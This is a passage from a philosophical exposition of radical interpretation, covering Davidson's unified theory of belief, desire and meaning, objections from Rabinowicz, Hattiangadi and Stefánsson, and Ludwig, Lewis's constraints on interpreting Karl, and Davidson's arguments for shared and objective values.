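No transitive ranking meets both. Suppose that A is better than B, and let X be "exactly one of A and B". X is no better than A and no worse than B, by the condition about "exactly one". If X is worse than A, we can apply the condition again, to A and X. Exactly one of A and X is true just when B is true, so B is no worse than X, and the two are therefore level. So X is level with either A or B. It is also level with either "not A" or "not B", by the same reasoning, because exactly one of these is true just when exactly one of A and B is. So A or B is level with "not A" or "not B", and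 the four sentences cannot all differ in rank.

The dessert example shows that we should give up the condition about "exactly one". The example's two sentences and their negations have desirabilities of 1, 1.5, 3 and 2, so all four differ, but this condition fails. Rabinowicz explains that the condition looked evident because it holds when A and B cannot both be true, and also for someone who judges each sentence by the worst way it could come true. Such a person never ranks A, B and their negations at four different levels.

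Davidson switched to "not both" in 1980 and thanked Kanger for refining the new test. Rabinowicz found that words with other meanings can still pass the test. "Neither … nor" passes because it turns the sentence that should be a logical truth into a contradiction. Jeffrey assigns no desirability value to contradictions, so no preference can be evidence against the mistaken reading. The interpreter can exclude this case by checking that the agent ranks the supposed logical truth at all. A phrase like "it is improbable that both", which is not one of the connectives Davidson considered, is harder to exclude.

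The test may also be circular. It assumes that the cook maximises expected utility rather than, say, judging everything by the worst case, but the interpreter cannot check this until he knows which of her words mean "not" and "or". Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer both problems by trial and error. The interpreter can suppose that "zek" means "not both", work out the rest of the theory, and try another word if her preferences do not fit.

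Rabinowicz is more worried about the size of the cook's language. The representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory requires that every consistent proposition have a stronger consistent one, and that every set of propositions, even an infinite one, have a proposition exactly as strong as all its members together. The sentences of a language cannot meet both requirements. Suppose the cook's language has infinitely many basic sentences, and take a set that contains, for each of them, either that sentence or its negation. A sentence as strong as the whole set would settle whether each sentence in her language is true, so no consistent sentence could be stronger.

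An interpreter might manage with an approximate result, but Rabinowicz notes that Davidson never showed that one is available. Rabinowicz also notes that the proof uses these requirements to show that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, not how far they are unique. This may help Davidson a little, because an interpreter who has already found numbers that fit the cook's preferences does not need a theorem to prove that such numbers exist.

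### A trilemma for the interpreter

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a broader objection to interpretationists who hope to show that the physical facts settle what people believe, want and mean. Such interpretationists need a method that starts from facts an interpreter could learn without already knowing anything about a person's mind, works for ordinary people, and yields only the correct interpretation of them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

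Jeffrey's theorem does not fully determine the agent's beliefs, as the cook's stew competition showed. In the unified theory, the meanings of her words are not fully determined either. Here are the numbers from the worked example beside a rival set, calculated in the same way as the rival account of the competition (with c = −1/5).

| Sentence | Belief (original) | Desirability (original) | Belief (rival) | Desirability (rival) |
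|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lomi | 1/3 | 2 | 1/5 | 10/3 |
| Not Lomi | 2/3 | −1 | 4/5 | −5/6 |
| Tavo | 2/3 | 2 | 2/5 | 10/3 |
| Not Tavo | 1/3 | −4 | 3/5 | −20/9 |

Both accounts put the four sentences in the same order. But if people hold a sentence true when they think it more likely than not, the cook holds "Tavo" true on the original account and its negation true on the rival. If there is a visitor at the door, an interpreter who wants her to be right has a reason to translate "Tavo" as "There is a visitor" on the original account, and as something like "The doorstep is empty" on the rival. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that no behaviour settles how confident someone must be to count as holding a sentence true.

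Davidson has a partial reply. Rival accounts can differ widely about sentences the cook is only fairly confident of, but as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson acknowledge, they differ little about anything she finds almost impossible. They must therefore also nearly agree about what she finds almost certain. When the visitor is standing in front of her, both accounts will say she is almost certain of the same sentence, and the interpreter can use such occasions to translate "Tavo". He can then ask how confident she could reasonably be when she has only heard footsteps, and reject accounts that make her confidence absurd. But this works only where he has a view about how confident she should be, and the footsteps might reasonably leave one person 2/3 confident and another 2/5.

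Savage's theorem avoids this uncertainty but doesn't apply to ordinary people, because it requires preferences about acts that nobody could perform. This is especially awkward for interpretationists who treat the theorem's conditions as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, because they would have to say that anyone without those preferences has no beliefs or desires. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that Savage needs only two acts that each have the same consequence in every state, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the meteorite example makes even two implausible.

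Interpretationists can deny that anyone has to meet such conditions exactly. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, notes that Lewis took only "near-enough" rationality to be necessary for having beliefs and desires, and regarded decision theory's perfectly rational agent as an idealisation. Another response is to weaken the theorems' assumptions. *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) does this, and *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) presents a theorem for measuring partly irrational agents' degrees of belief from their preferences. These theorems answer the complaint that only ideal agents qualify, but they help a radical interpreter only if he could discover the preferences they rely on and if they leave few rival interpretations.

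Theorems that add further facts to Jeffrey's theory, as Joyce's and Bradley's do, face the problem of inaccessibility, because behaviour does not reveal those facts. Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. Davidson's interpreter can present the cook with conditional sentences in her own language, but he cannot pick out those sentences at the stage when he needs them, because Bradley's "if" is not definable in terms of "not both". If he assumes that her "if" is definable in this way, her preferences among conditionals no longer fix her beliefs.

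The trilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive facts about the mind from physical facts using these theorems alone. Elliott argues that this was not Lewis's plan. On his reading, Lewis expected that choices and sensory evidence would not settle a person's beliefs and desires, and relied on further limits on what a person can believe or want. The trilemma also does not fully apply to Davidson. He did not think that we could reduce mental concepts to physical ones, his evidence already includes an attitude to sentences, and he allowed several correct interpretations of the same person.

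### Can there be beliefs if interpretations differ?

Rawling argues that Davidson cannot accept this. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter must find the cook's beliefs largely true, so the cook must have some. Davidson also holds that there is no more to her beliefs than a radical interpreter could find out, and that the evidence fits more than one interpretation. Rawling concludes from these two claims that she has no beliefs. If radical interpretation requires her to have beliefs and also implies that she has none, it is impossible.

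Davidson would reply that acceptable interpretations differ only as scales of measurement do. Rawling answers that different scales of length measure the same objects, and he finds nothing that plays the role of those objects in the case of beliefs. Suppose the cook's hand moves to her ear. On one interpretation she is signalling to someone, and on another she is scratching an itch. The signal requires beliefs and desires about the other person, and the scratch may require none. The interpretations therefore do not describe the same attitudes in different terms. Rawling thinks they need agree only about how she is disposed to move in various circumstances, which would make her beliefs only useful fictions. Davidson could hardly accept this, since he holds that beliefs and desires cause actions.

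Rawling's conclusion seems too strong. If acceptable interpretations disagree about whether the cook is signalling, there may be no fact about whether she is. But there could still be a fact about whether she believes there is a pot in front of her, provided that every acceptable interpretation includes this belief. Charity may well ensure that they all do. Rawling was discussing a book by the philosophers Kirk Ludwig and Ernie Lepore. Ludwig doubts that there are enough constraints to fix a single set of attitudes across all interpretations. But he suggests that charity can avoid contradiction if it requires each interpretation to make most of the beliefs it attributes true, without requiring different interpretations to attribute the same beliefs. He admits that this doesn't make the result consistent with everything else Davidson says.

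Ludwig thinks radical interpretation fails for a different reason. Whenever a visitor makes the cook confident of "Tavo", other things in the same causal chain have happened too, perhaps including the doorbell ringing. The interpreter could translate "Tavo" as "There is a visitor" or as "The bell has rung", and might be able to build a theory that fits all her behaviour from either translation. He cannot treat the two translations as equivalent, because they mean different things in his own language. The comparison with temperature would help only if his language drew distinctions that hers could not, as numbers have features that temperatures lack, but she may speak a language as rich as his.

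Ludwig therefore proposes to let the interpreter assume from the start that the people he interprets are psychologically like us in certain respects. If the cook takes the sort of interest in visitors that we do, "There is a visitor" is a more likely translation than one about the bell. Davidson's interpreter cannot start with this assumption, because he has to justify everything he says about the cook's psychology from her behaviour.

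## What rules out absurd attributions of desire?

To attribute desires, an interpreter needs something like Ludwig's assumption that other people are psychologically like us. Without it, he can attribute desires as strange as he likes to anyone, provided he also attributes strange beliefs to match.

Suppose the cook has friends to dinner and will never find out how they slept afterwards. Here are a kind account and a spiteful account of her attitudes, on a scale where not inviting them has a utility of 0.

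| What happens after dinner | Belief (kind) | Utility (kind) | Belief (spiteful) | Utility (spiteful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends sleep well | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Her friends are ill all night | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |

Inviting them has an expected utility of 8 on both accounts, since each adds 0.9 × 10 to 0.1 × (−10). So the invitation makes equal sense whether she hopes her friends will sleep well and is fairly sure they will, or hopes they will be ill and is fairly sure of that. Watching her for longer won't help us choose between the accounts, because nothing she sees or does depends on how they slept. Perhaps she would be upset if she phoned the next morning and heard that they had been ill. An interpreter who favours the spiteful account must then grant that she does not want illness she hears about, but he can still claim that she wants illness she never hears about.

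Lewis gave a general version of this argument in 1983. If two possible worlds are alike in everything the agent observes and does, an interpreter can swap the probabilities and utilities he assigns to them and explain her behaviour just as well. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention another odd account, due to the philosopher Robert Williams, on which an agent thinks events outside her immediate surroundings are very unlikely and does not care about them. Both accounts make the agent perfectly coherent, so if they are wrong, something other than coherence must rule them out.

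### Wanting a saucer of mud

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe discussed a simpler case in *Intention* (1957). She asks us to imagine telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". The other person will probably ask what it is for. If we reply that we just want it, he may guess that we are doing philosophy. Otherwise he will try to find out what we see in the mud. It might be a symbol of something, or we might want one thing in the world to call our own.

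Anscombe concludes that people must see what they want as good in some way. This is a weak requirement, because things can be good in many ways and people can be wrong about whether what they want is good. She thinks that even Satan's "Evil, be thou my good" makes sense if he can say what is good about evil, for instance that choosing it keeps his will free. The person who just wants mud can't say what is good about having it.

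A purpose can easily make the want intelligible. A potter might want a saucer of mud to test a glaze, and a gardener might want to measure its acidity. Lewis therefore restricted his own version of the claim to basic desires, which do not depend on wanting anything else. Lewis says, in a line that Elliott quotes, that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

Some people crave and eat earth or clay, a condition called pica. This is not quite a counterexample, because we can understand wanting to eat something for its taste or texture, even if we would hate the taste of clay, whereas Anscombe's speaker does not want to eat the mud, touch it or look at it. But an interpreter who had never heard of pica might have dismissed the craving as impossible, so what we find unintelligible depends partly on how many kinds of people we know about.

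### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) tried to list the constraints that any interpretation must meet. He supposes that we know every physical fact about his imaginary subject Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, and how all this would have gone in other circumstances. From these facts, we have to work out what Karl believes and desires, both in our words and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis grants us more knowledge than any real observer could have because he is asking how far the physical facts determine the rest.

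He takes his constraints from common sense, which he thinks of as a theory of how people's beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what they perceive and to what they do. He holds that this theory also defines "belief" and "desire", so that nothing counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the theory. On this view, an absurd attribution is worse than improbable, because a state that fits the theory badly enough isn't a desire.

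Under the Rationalization Principle, the constraint that deals with action, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should attribute attitudes on which raising it was a good idea. Lewis would like to make this precise with decision theory. The way Karl behaved should have at least as high an expected utility as any other way he could have behaved. By "behaviour" Lewis means bare movements, such as Karl's fingers following a certain path. Signing a cheque does not count, because we could not know that Karl was signing one without knowing something about his intentions.

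The spiteful account of the cook satisfies this principle, so we need another to exclude it. The Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. A crude version would give him our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow it. Lewis thinks this is uncharitable to someone whose life has given him no reason to agree with us, or has led him into an understandable mistake. He suggests that Karl and we should instead share two things, at least approximately. One is a method of forming beliefs from evidence, and the other is a set of basic values:

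- method (our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and method (Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs
- values (our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and values (Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Suppose we want to eat the mushrooms in the fridge and Karl wants to throw them away. If he has read a false report that they are poisonous, the same method and the same concern for health could produce both desires. Different evidence doesn't explain every difference in desire, however. Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel, and Lewis allows that training can alter someone's basic values as well as his beliefs. Since we can't tell from common sense how much training alters them, he advises against applying the principle too strictly.

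His other four constraints mostly concern language:

- **Truthfulness:** If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion. He should expect the same of others, and believe that there is a lion when he hears them say it.
- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What Karl is disposed to say should normally show what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive people or keep a secret.
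- **Triangle:** Karl's beliefs and desires should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis considers several ways of using these constraints. One follows Davidson's early plan of starting from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis doubts that this is adequate, partly because it gives too little weight to what beliefs lead people to do. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from Karl's behaviour and life history, and then what Karl's words mean. In the first step, Karl's remarks are only more behaviour to explain, so we cannot yet learn what appeals to him about a saucer of mud by asking him. We therefore have to rely largely on charity to decide what he wants.

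### Reasonable desires and shared desires

Lewis later divided the constraints into principles of fit, which concern how attitudes relate to perception and behaviour, and principles of humanity. The principles of humanity require an interpreter to attribute attitudes that we would think reasonable "for one who has lived the life that he has lived", as Elliott quotes him. They limit which basic desires a person can have, which hypotheses she can find plausible before she has evidence, and what her beliefs and desires can be about. The last limit counts against attitudes with gerrymandered contents, such as the desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live an even number of weeks. Someone with this desire who knew that she was born on a Tuesday would act exactly as if she simply wanted a long life.

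The spiteful account of the cook fails the test of plausibility because it makes her 90% sure that her friends will be ill, although she has no evidence for it. Suppose instead that she is 90% sure they will sleep well, as on the kind account, and that she assigns a utility of 7 to their sleeping well and 17 to their being ill. Inviting them still has an expected utility of 8, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8. She would still rather that her friends were ill, but her beliefs are now sensible, so an interpreter who wants to exclude this account has to appeal to what it is reasonable for her to want.

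The interpreter can allow that people sometimes want a friend to be ill. If the cook had discovered that one of her guests had cheated her, we could understand why she might want that guest to be ill. The difficulty is that nothing in her life explains the desire, and that it would disappear whenever she was going to hear about the illness. A desire can be reasonable even if the interpreter does not share it. An interpreter who hates raw eel and has never borne a grudge can attribute a taste for eel or a wish for revenge to someone else, if he can see how a person with that life might come to have it.

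The name "principle of humanity" comes from the philosopher Richard Grandy, who proposed in 1973 that an interpreter should make the relations among a person's beliefs, her desires and the world as much like ours as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher". Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person with a martini is a philosopher in the garden, where Paul can't see him. To make Paul's belief true, we would say that he was talking about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks it better to attribute to Paul a mistake that anyone might make than a true belief he had no way of acquiring. Byrne, following the philosopher Simon Blackburn, says that an interpreter who follows the principle of charity tries to maximise truth, while one who follows the principle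 of humanity tries to maximise intelligibility.

We can make the same distinction for desires. Suppose a colleague humiliates a man, and the man spends weeks arranging for the colleague to lose his job. If the man has never cared about the firm's efficiency, a desire for revenge makes much better sense of what he does than a concern for efficiency would, even if the interpreter approves of efficiency and thinks revenge worthless. We can understand his desire without sharing it, as we can with Paul's mistake about the martini.

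Susan Hurley, in *Natural Reasons* (1989), argues that values limit which preferences are "eligible", meaning which ones an interpreter may attribute to anyone. Without such a limit, an interpreter could remove any inconsistency by dividing the options more finely, as the case of Broome's traveller Maurice showed. Hurley's limit requires only that a preference be intelligible, not that it be correct. A desire for revenge is eligible because we know what people see in revenge, whether or not anyone ought to want it. Davidson's inference from charity to objective values therefore needs more than the claim that people's preferences must be eligible.

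### Whose standard of reasonableness?

An interpreter must have some view of what is reasonable, and interpreters differ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret an agent charitably and reach different results. Their disagreement is only a nuisance if charity is a method for finding out what the agent wants, but it is a serious problem if the most charitable interpretation determines what she wants, because there would then be three answers.

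Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity goes only by our opinion of what Karl ought to believe and desire. He replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer to someone trying to find out about Karl, but it doesn't explain why our opinion should help to determine the facts about him.

A better answer comes from Lewis, who holds that concepts like desire are "common property" and that the theory defining them must be too. The standard then belongs to common sense, not to any particular interpreter. The theory doesn't need an interpreter, which is why Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretivist. Even if I find a fondness for opera baffling, I can recognise opera as the sort of thing people like, and my own tastes don't affect what anyone else wants.

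But common sense varies too. Suppose everyone in a society finds it unintelligible that a woman should want never to marry. When one woman there turns down every suitor, her neighbours conclude that somebody has bewitched her. Lewis could say that the limits on desire are only presumptions, and that her behaviour overturns this one. Elliott says that principles of humanity serve mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, so they would not count for much against a lifetime of refusals. The neighbours' prejudice would matter more if she had refused only one suitor, since she might have disliked him or might not have wanted to marry anyone.

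Lewis could add that if the neighbours' theory of people differs enough from ours, their word for "want" does not mean quite what ours does. Then they would not really be disagreeing with us when they say she does not want to stay single. This is hard to believe, since it seems obvious that they have misunderstood her.

Lewis also allows a single person to be extremely irrational. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he makes room for a madman whose states of mind have none of their usual causes and effects, although he adds that "not anything goes". If there were too many such cases, the states would lose their claim to be beliefs and desires. Lewis explains how the madman is possible in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). To interpret a person, Karl, we should find the interpretation that works best for his kind, which is usually humanity, and apply it to him. Lewis compares him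 to a defective pocket calculator. Engineers know which hardware state stores a particular number in a given register because of what that state does in other calculators of the same model. When the faulty calculator is in this state, it stores the number too, whatever it goes on to do with it. Likewise, a man might want to be famous although he runs away from anyone who could make him so, if he is in the state that makes other people seek fame.

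This helps Lewis with cases of severe irrationality. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022) criticise his view, denying that having a belief guarantees any connection with the other states that would be rational given that belief. But according to Schwarz's *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, Lewis requires such connections only under normal conditions. The drawback is that we can infer less about any one person from charity. If it applies primarily to human beings in general, it is compatible with a few people having thoroughly unreasonable desires.

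### When the constraints conflict

Suppose a woman puts a fresh saucer of mud on her windowsill every morning. When she was a child, her grandmother taught her that mud draws the damp out of a house. She puts it out in dry weather too, though dry weather is rare where she lives, and she puts it out when her neighbours are away, as they often are. When a visitor mentions it she says, "It's only a joke. It doesn't do anything." Here are three explanations:

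- **Craving:** She wants the mud for its own sake.
- **Damp:** She wants a dry house and believes that mud will help.
- **Joke:** She wants to puzzle the neighbours.

Three of Lewis's constraints rank these explanations differently.

| Constraint | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Craving | Damp | Joke |
| Charity | Damp | Joke | Craving |
| Truthfulness | Joke | Craving | Damp |

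A craving would explain why she puts out the mud every morning. A worry about damp would not explain the dry mornings, and a joke would not explain the mornings when the neighbours are away, which are more numerous. Charity favours the desire for a dry house, which is sensible even if the belief behind it is only understandable. Truthfulness favours the joke, because both of her remarks would then be sincere. Only the second would be sincere if she has a craving, and neither would be if she is worried about damp.

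Going by the majority of the three constraints doesn't identify a best explanation. The craving ranks above the damp on two constraints, the damp ranks above the joke on two, and the joke ranks above the craving on two. So whichever explanation we choose, another ranks above it on two of the three constraints.

Hattiangadi calls the task of combining the constraints into a single verdict the aggregation problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule that uses only the voters' rankings can do all of the following: produce a consistent ranking whatever the voters prefer, respect their unanimous preferences, compare any two candidates only by how voters rank those two, and prevent any one voter from always getting their way. Arrow's proof also applies if the "voters" are constraints and the "candidates" are interpretations. An interpretationist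 can object that constraints, unlike voters, may not produce every pattern of rankings, but the example of the woman with the mud contains one of the patterns that cause trouble.

One response is to ask how badly each explanation does on each constraint, not just how the constraints rank them. We would then need to know how many unexplained mornings are as bad as one bedrock craving for mud, and common sense does not seem to provide an answer. Another response is to give one constraint priority. Elliott reads Lewis as treating fit as more important than humanity. But if fit always came first, we would have to say that the woman craves mud, since that explains her behaviour best. The principles of humanity are supposed to prevent this sort of attribution. More facts about her might help. If she stopped as soon as she moved to a house without damp, the craving would no longer fit best. But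 further facts may not always make the constraints agree.

Lewis accepts that the constraints may not single out one interpretation. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case where no interpretation meets every constraint and several compromises are equally good. In such cases, he holds, there is no fact about which compromise is correct. He later suggested two ways of describing someone in this position. One is to credit her only with the attitudes on which the best interpretations agree. The woman would then want mud on her windowsill but have no determinate further reason for wanting it. The other, more daring way is to credit her with every attitude that any of the best interpretations assigns. She would then believe both that the mud keeps out the damp and that it does nothing.

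Whether a tie between interpretations is acceptable depends on what we expect from a theory of interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would count a tie as a failure because they demand a method that yields only the correct interpretation. Lewis requires only that two physically identical people have the same attitudes, and they can meet this requirement if their attitudes are indeterminate in the same way.

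He is much less willing to accept that two very different interpretations might both meet every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he says, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He drew this kind of conclusion from his own argument about swapping worlds, which showed that fit alone allows the spiteful account of the cook. He inferred that there must also be limits on what people can reasonably want. He calls his position a "credo", and it is hard to see what could refute it, since he would take any counterexample as a reason to look for another constraint.

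## Why might understanding someone require sharing some of their values?

Lewis's limits on what people can reasonably want leave room for many desires that an interpreter does not share, such as a taste for raw eel or a wish for revenge. Davidson held, more boldly, that we can understand people only if we share their most basic values, and that those values are mostly correct. He had already argued for a similar conclusion about beliefs, and had used it against sceptics who doubt that we know anything about the world around us. In *Finding Value in Davidson*, Myers (2004) asks whether an argument against sceptics about objective values can follow the same pattern, which depends on what makes the argument about beliefs work.

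### The argument about beliefs

Suppose the interpreter is staying with the cook and knows none of her language. The cook holds the sentence "Pelu" true on some days and not on others.

1. The interpreter can tell that the cook holds "Pelu" true without knowing what it means.
2. This depends on both its meaning and her beliefs, so he has to assume something about one to work out the other.
3. He can see what in their shared surroundings leads her to hold it true. She does so when it starts raining, and no longer does when the rain stops.
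4. Charity tells him to assume that, in a case as plain as this, she believes what he would believe. He therefore takes her to believe that it is raining, and takes "Pelu" to mean that it is raining.
5. He interprets her other simple sentences in the same way. If he succeeds, he will find that she mostly agrees with him about their surroundings.
6. There is no more to what she believes than a fully informed interpreter could find out in this way.
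7. So her simplest beliefs are generally about the things that cause them, and most of these beliefs are true.

In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis traces the strategy to Ramsey's method of holding one unknown fixed while solving for another. Davidson's interpreter fixes the cook's beliefs by assuming they are true, and can then work out what her words mean.

He could not make progress by assuming that she is usually wrong, because that would leave too many possible meanings for her words. If she is mistaking rain for sunshine, "Pelu" could mean that it is sunny, but she might equally be mistaking the rain for snow or a passing cart. He can most easily allow for mistakes he would make himself in her position. Davidson gives the example of someone who does not know that dogs bark, and so may not realise on a dark night that there is a dog in front of him.

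Holism also guarantees some true beliefs, as the cook's confusion of parsley with sage showed, but these are not enough to answer a sceptic. In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson grants that someone who thinks she sees a snake must know what snakes are like, such as that they have no legs, and that she could know this even if there were no snakes. To show that people are largely right about what exists, he needs the third step, in which real things cause their beliefs.

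The sixth step is the hardest to defend, because it is not obvious why the conditions for interpreting a stranger should tell us what beliefs are. Davidson once wrote that we engage in radical interpretation whenever we understand anyone, but Ellis reports that he later gave this up. Davidson also argued that language is by nature public, so the evidence for what people mean must be available to any potential interpreter. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, replies that a language works if its users understand one another in their actual circumstances. It does not follow that every interpreter could understand them in every circumstance. Ellis concludes that Davidson assumes, without establishing it, that minds are open to interpretation. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept the first five steps as good advice to interpreters and still deny that the cook's beliefs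 have to be true.

### Which cause is the belief about?

The third step leaves open which of a belief's many causes the belief is about, as in the example of the visitor and the doorbell. Ludwig also gives the example of a woman watching television. She is thinking about what is on the screen, but the causes of her thoughts also include the light in front of her eyes, the cable box at the edge of the yard, the television station and, ultimately, the Big Bang.

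Davidson's answer is triangulation, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses to it. The two people and the thing are the corners of the triangle. Suppose the lid of a pot rattles, and the cook and the interpreter both turn round and notice each other turning. The light that reaches one person's eyes plays no part in the other's response. The two chains of causes meet at the pot, so the pot is what they are thinking about. To find out which feature of the pot the cook has in mind, the interpreter can look for something that is present whenever she responds and absent when she does not.

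Triangulation excludes causes that affect only one of the two people, but it still leaves too many. When two people watch television on a sofa, the causes they share include the screen, the cable box and the Big Bang. We cannot choose the nearest shared cause because, as Ludwig points out, that would be the radiation just in front of the screen.

Davidson also used triangulation to explain how people come to have the idea of a mistake. If the cook sees a hedgehog and says "Rabbit!", the interpreter can suppose either that she uses the word differently or that she has misidentified the animal, and he needs the idea of a mistake to consider the second possibility. Claudine Verheggen, who co-wrote the book on triangulation with Myers, combines the two uses. On her account, as Ludwig explains it, only people who have the idea of a mistake and talk to each other can settle which causes their words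 are about. Suppose two people go back to a blackberry bush and find no berries. One says this is the same bush and the berries have gone, while the other says they took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Neither can settle the matter just by deciding. Verheggen thinks someone who had always been alone could, because whatever seemed right to her would be right by her own standards.

Ludwig doubts that company makes this difference. A solitary person who makes the wrong decision may discover her mistake by acting on it. He also imagines Robin, an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person, who comes into existence by chance on a desert island. She has never spoken to anyone, but she behaves just as if she were picking berries, building a shelter and spelling out "HELP" in rocks on the beach. Friday, another accidental duplicate, appears on the far side of the island. If some bizarre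 interpretation fits Robin's behaviour as well as the natural one does, a matching interpretation should fit Friday's. The two interpretations should still fit together when Robin and Friday meet and start to talk.

So if a solitary person's behaviour and surroundings do not determine what she thinks, adding a companion will not determine it either. If they do determine it, Davidson has to give up the claim that nobody can think without having communicated with others. Ludwig says Davidson could keep almost everything else, including the claim that a thinker must be able to communicate. The argument about beliefs does not need the claim Davidson would give up, since it requires only that things in the cook's surroundings determine what her simplest beliefs are about.

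### Agreeing and being right

An interpreter who applies charity will find that the cook agrees with him, but they could both be wrong. Two people who think whales are fish will understand each other when they talk about whales, and each will count the other's belief as true.

Davidson tried to meet this objection in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world, including what would lead the cook to accept any of her sentences. He uses the same method as any other interpreter, so he finds that she mostly agrees with him. Since he is never wrong, she must be mostly right.

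But we have no reason to think that anyone omniscient is interpreting her. The argument shows at most that if such an interpreter existed and could understand her in Davidson's way, most of her beliefs would be true. To conclude anything about her actual beliefs, we have to assume that the interpreter's presence would not change what she believes or whether it is true. Perhaps we can grant this, since he might only watch. But we would still be assuming that he must find her mostly right to understand her. A sceptic will say that someone who knew everything might see exactly what she believes and that nearly all of it is false.

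Davidson can exclude this possibility only by insisting that her simplest beliefs are about whatever normally causes them. If we accept that, we no longer need the omniscient interpreter to show that these beliefs are normally true. Rain normally causes the belief she expresses by "Pelu", so the belief is about rain and is normally true.

So the argument depends on causes, and agreement alone would not be enough. In *The Objectivity of Values* (1995), Davidson denies that agreeing on something makes it true. But an argument from causes protects only beliefs closely tied to what people can observe. Suppose everyone in the cook's village thinks it thunders because the mountain is angry. An interpreter has to find that the villagers can tell when it is thundering and know which thing is the mountain, but he does not have to find any truth in their theory. For the argument to work for values,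 some judgements about what is good or right have to be more like the belief that it is raining than like the belief that the mountain is angry.

### Matching desires

Davidson gives two arguments about values and often doesn't distinguish them. One relies on the principle of charity, and he presents it most fully in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) and *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (1986). In his unified theory, an interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings together, so an interpreter who makes assumptions about the cook's beliefs must also make some about her desires.

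Suppose an interpreter has decided that a speaker's sentence "Fenna" means either "The soup is hot" or "The soup has burnt". She grows confident of it when the soup has been on the stove for a long time, which fits both meanings. She also clearly wants it to be true. If he assumes she wants roughly what he would want, he will translate it as "The soup is hot". He may have to reconsider if she is most confident of it when smoke is pouring from the pan. Davidson accepts that interpreters will sometimes have to translate a sentence the speaker welcomes as one they themselves believe with regret. But he thinks such cases must be exceptions, because we could not interpret anyone if they were the rule.

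He applies both parts of charity to preferences, but he allows more disagreement about preferences than about beliefs. He also usually allows more disagreement about the value of a particular act than about general principles. Still, he holds that we should always presume that similar causes lead the two people to similar evaluations.

Davidson used this argument to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. Suppose a woman is selling a house that Ben and Clara both want, and she judges that Ben wants it more. Economists have found it hard to say what could make this judgement true, because the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary. If we doubled all of Ben's utilities and left Clara's alone, we would predict the same choices. Harsanyi argues against positing hidden differences, so on his view we should assume that people who behave alike want things equally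 strongly. Davidson replies that this assumption does not help to explain any behaviour. In his view the seller needs no extra principle, because she already used her own values as a common standard to work out what Ben and Clara each want.

This may explain why we find such comparisons so natural, but how it supplies the missing unit is less clear. The seller might understand that both buyers want a garden and a short walk to work, as she would, without being able to tell whether Ben wants these things twice as much as Clara does.

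A more serious difficulty is that charity leads only to agreement with the interpreter. Suppose the cook and the interpreter both grew up among people who enjoyed public executions and saw nothing wrong with them. Each would easily attribute this attitude to the other, but that would not make it right. So even if understanding people requires sharing values with them, those values may be wrong. To show that they are correct, Davidson needs something that connects values with the world, as rain connects "Pelu" with the weather.

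### What causes people to value things

Davidson tries to supply this connection with his other argument. In *Expressing Evaluations*, he says that the objects of people's beliefs and values cause those beliefs and values, so an interpreter has to look for objects that affect both interpreter and speaker. According to *The Objectivity of Values*, precious things tend to make us prize them, just as red things tend to make us believe that they are red. We learn what someone means by "Good!", "That was wrong" or "How brave" the same way we learn what she means by "Rain!", by noticing what she applies the words to.

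Suppose the cook says "Oru!" when a boy pulls a dog out of a river, when a neighbour stands up to her landlord, and when her own small son goes back into a dark cellar. The interpreter sees what these different acts have in common and guesses that she is calling them brave. Then suppose she says "Oru!" of a man who runs away from a mouse. She may have misunderstood what he was doing, or be joking, or mean something else by the word. Davidson thinks the interpreter should conclude that he has translated her badly if he cannot trace the difference to ignorance or confusion on either side. The cook and the interpreter can disagree about whether an act was brave only if they largely agree about what bravery is, and this shared standard gives their dispute a right answer.

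Davidson calls values objective in the sense that the truth of a value judgement does not depend on who makes it or on the society that person lives in. Different acts can still be right in different circumstances. In an example he borrows from Plato, it is right to hand a weapon to a man surrounded by thieves, but wrong to hand it to someone who is deranged and might kill himself. Davidson also does not think that values must have a location in the world. Weights and colours have no location either, although the things that are heavy or green do.

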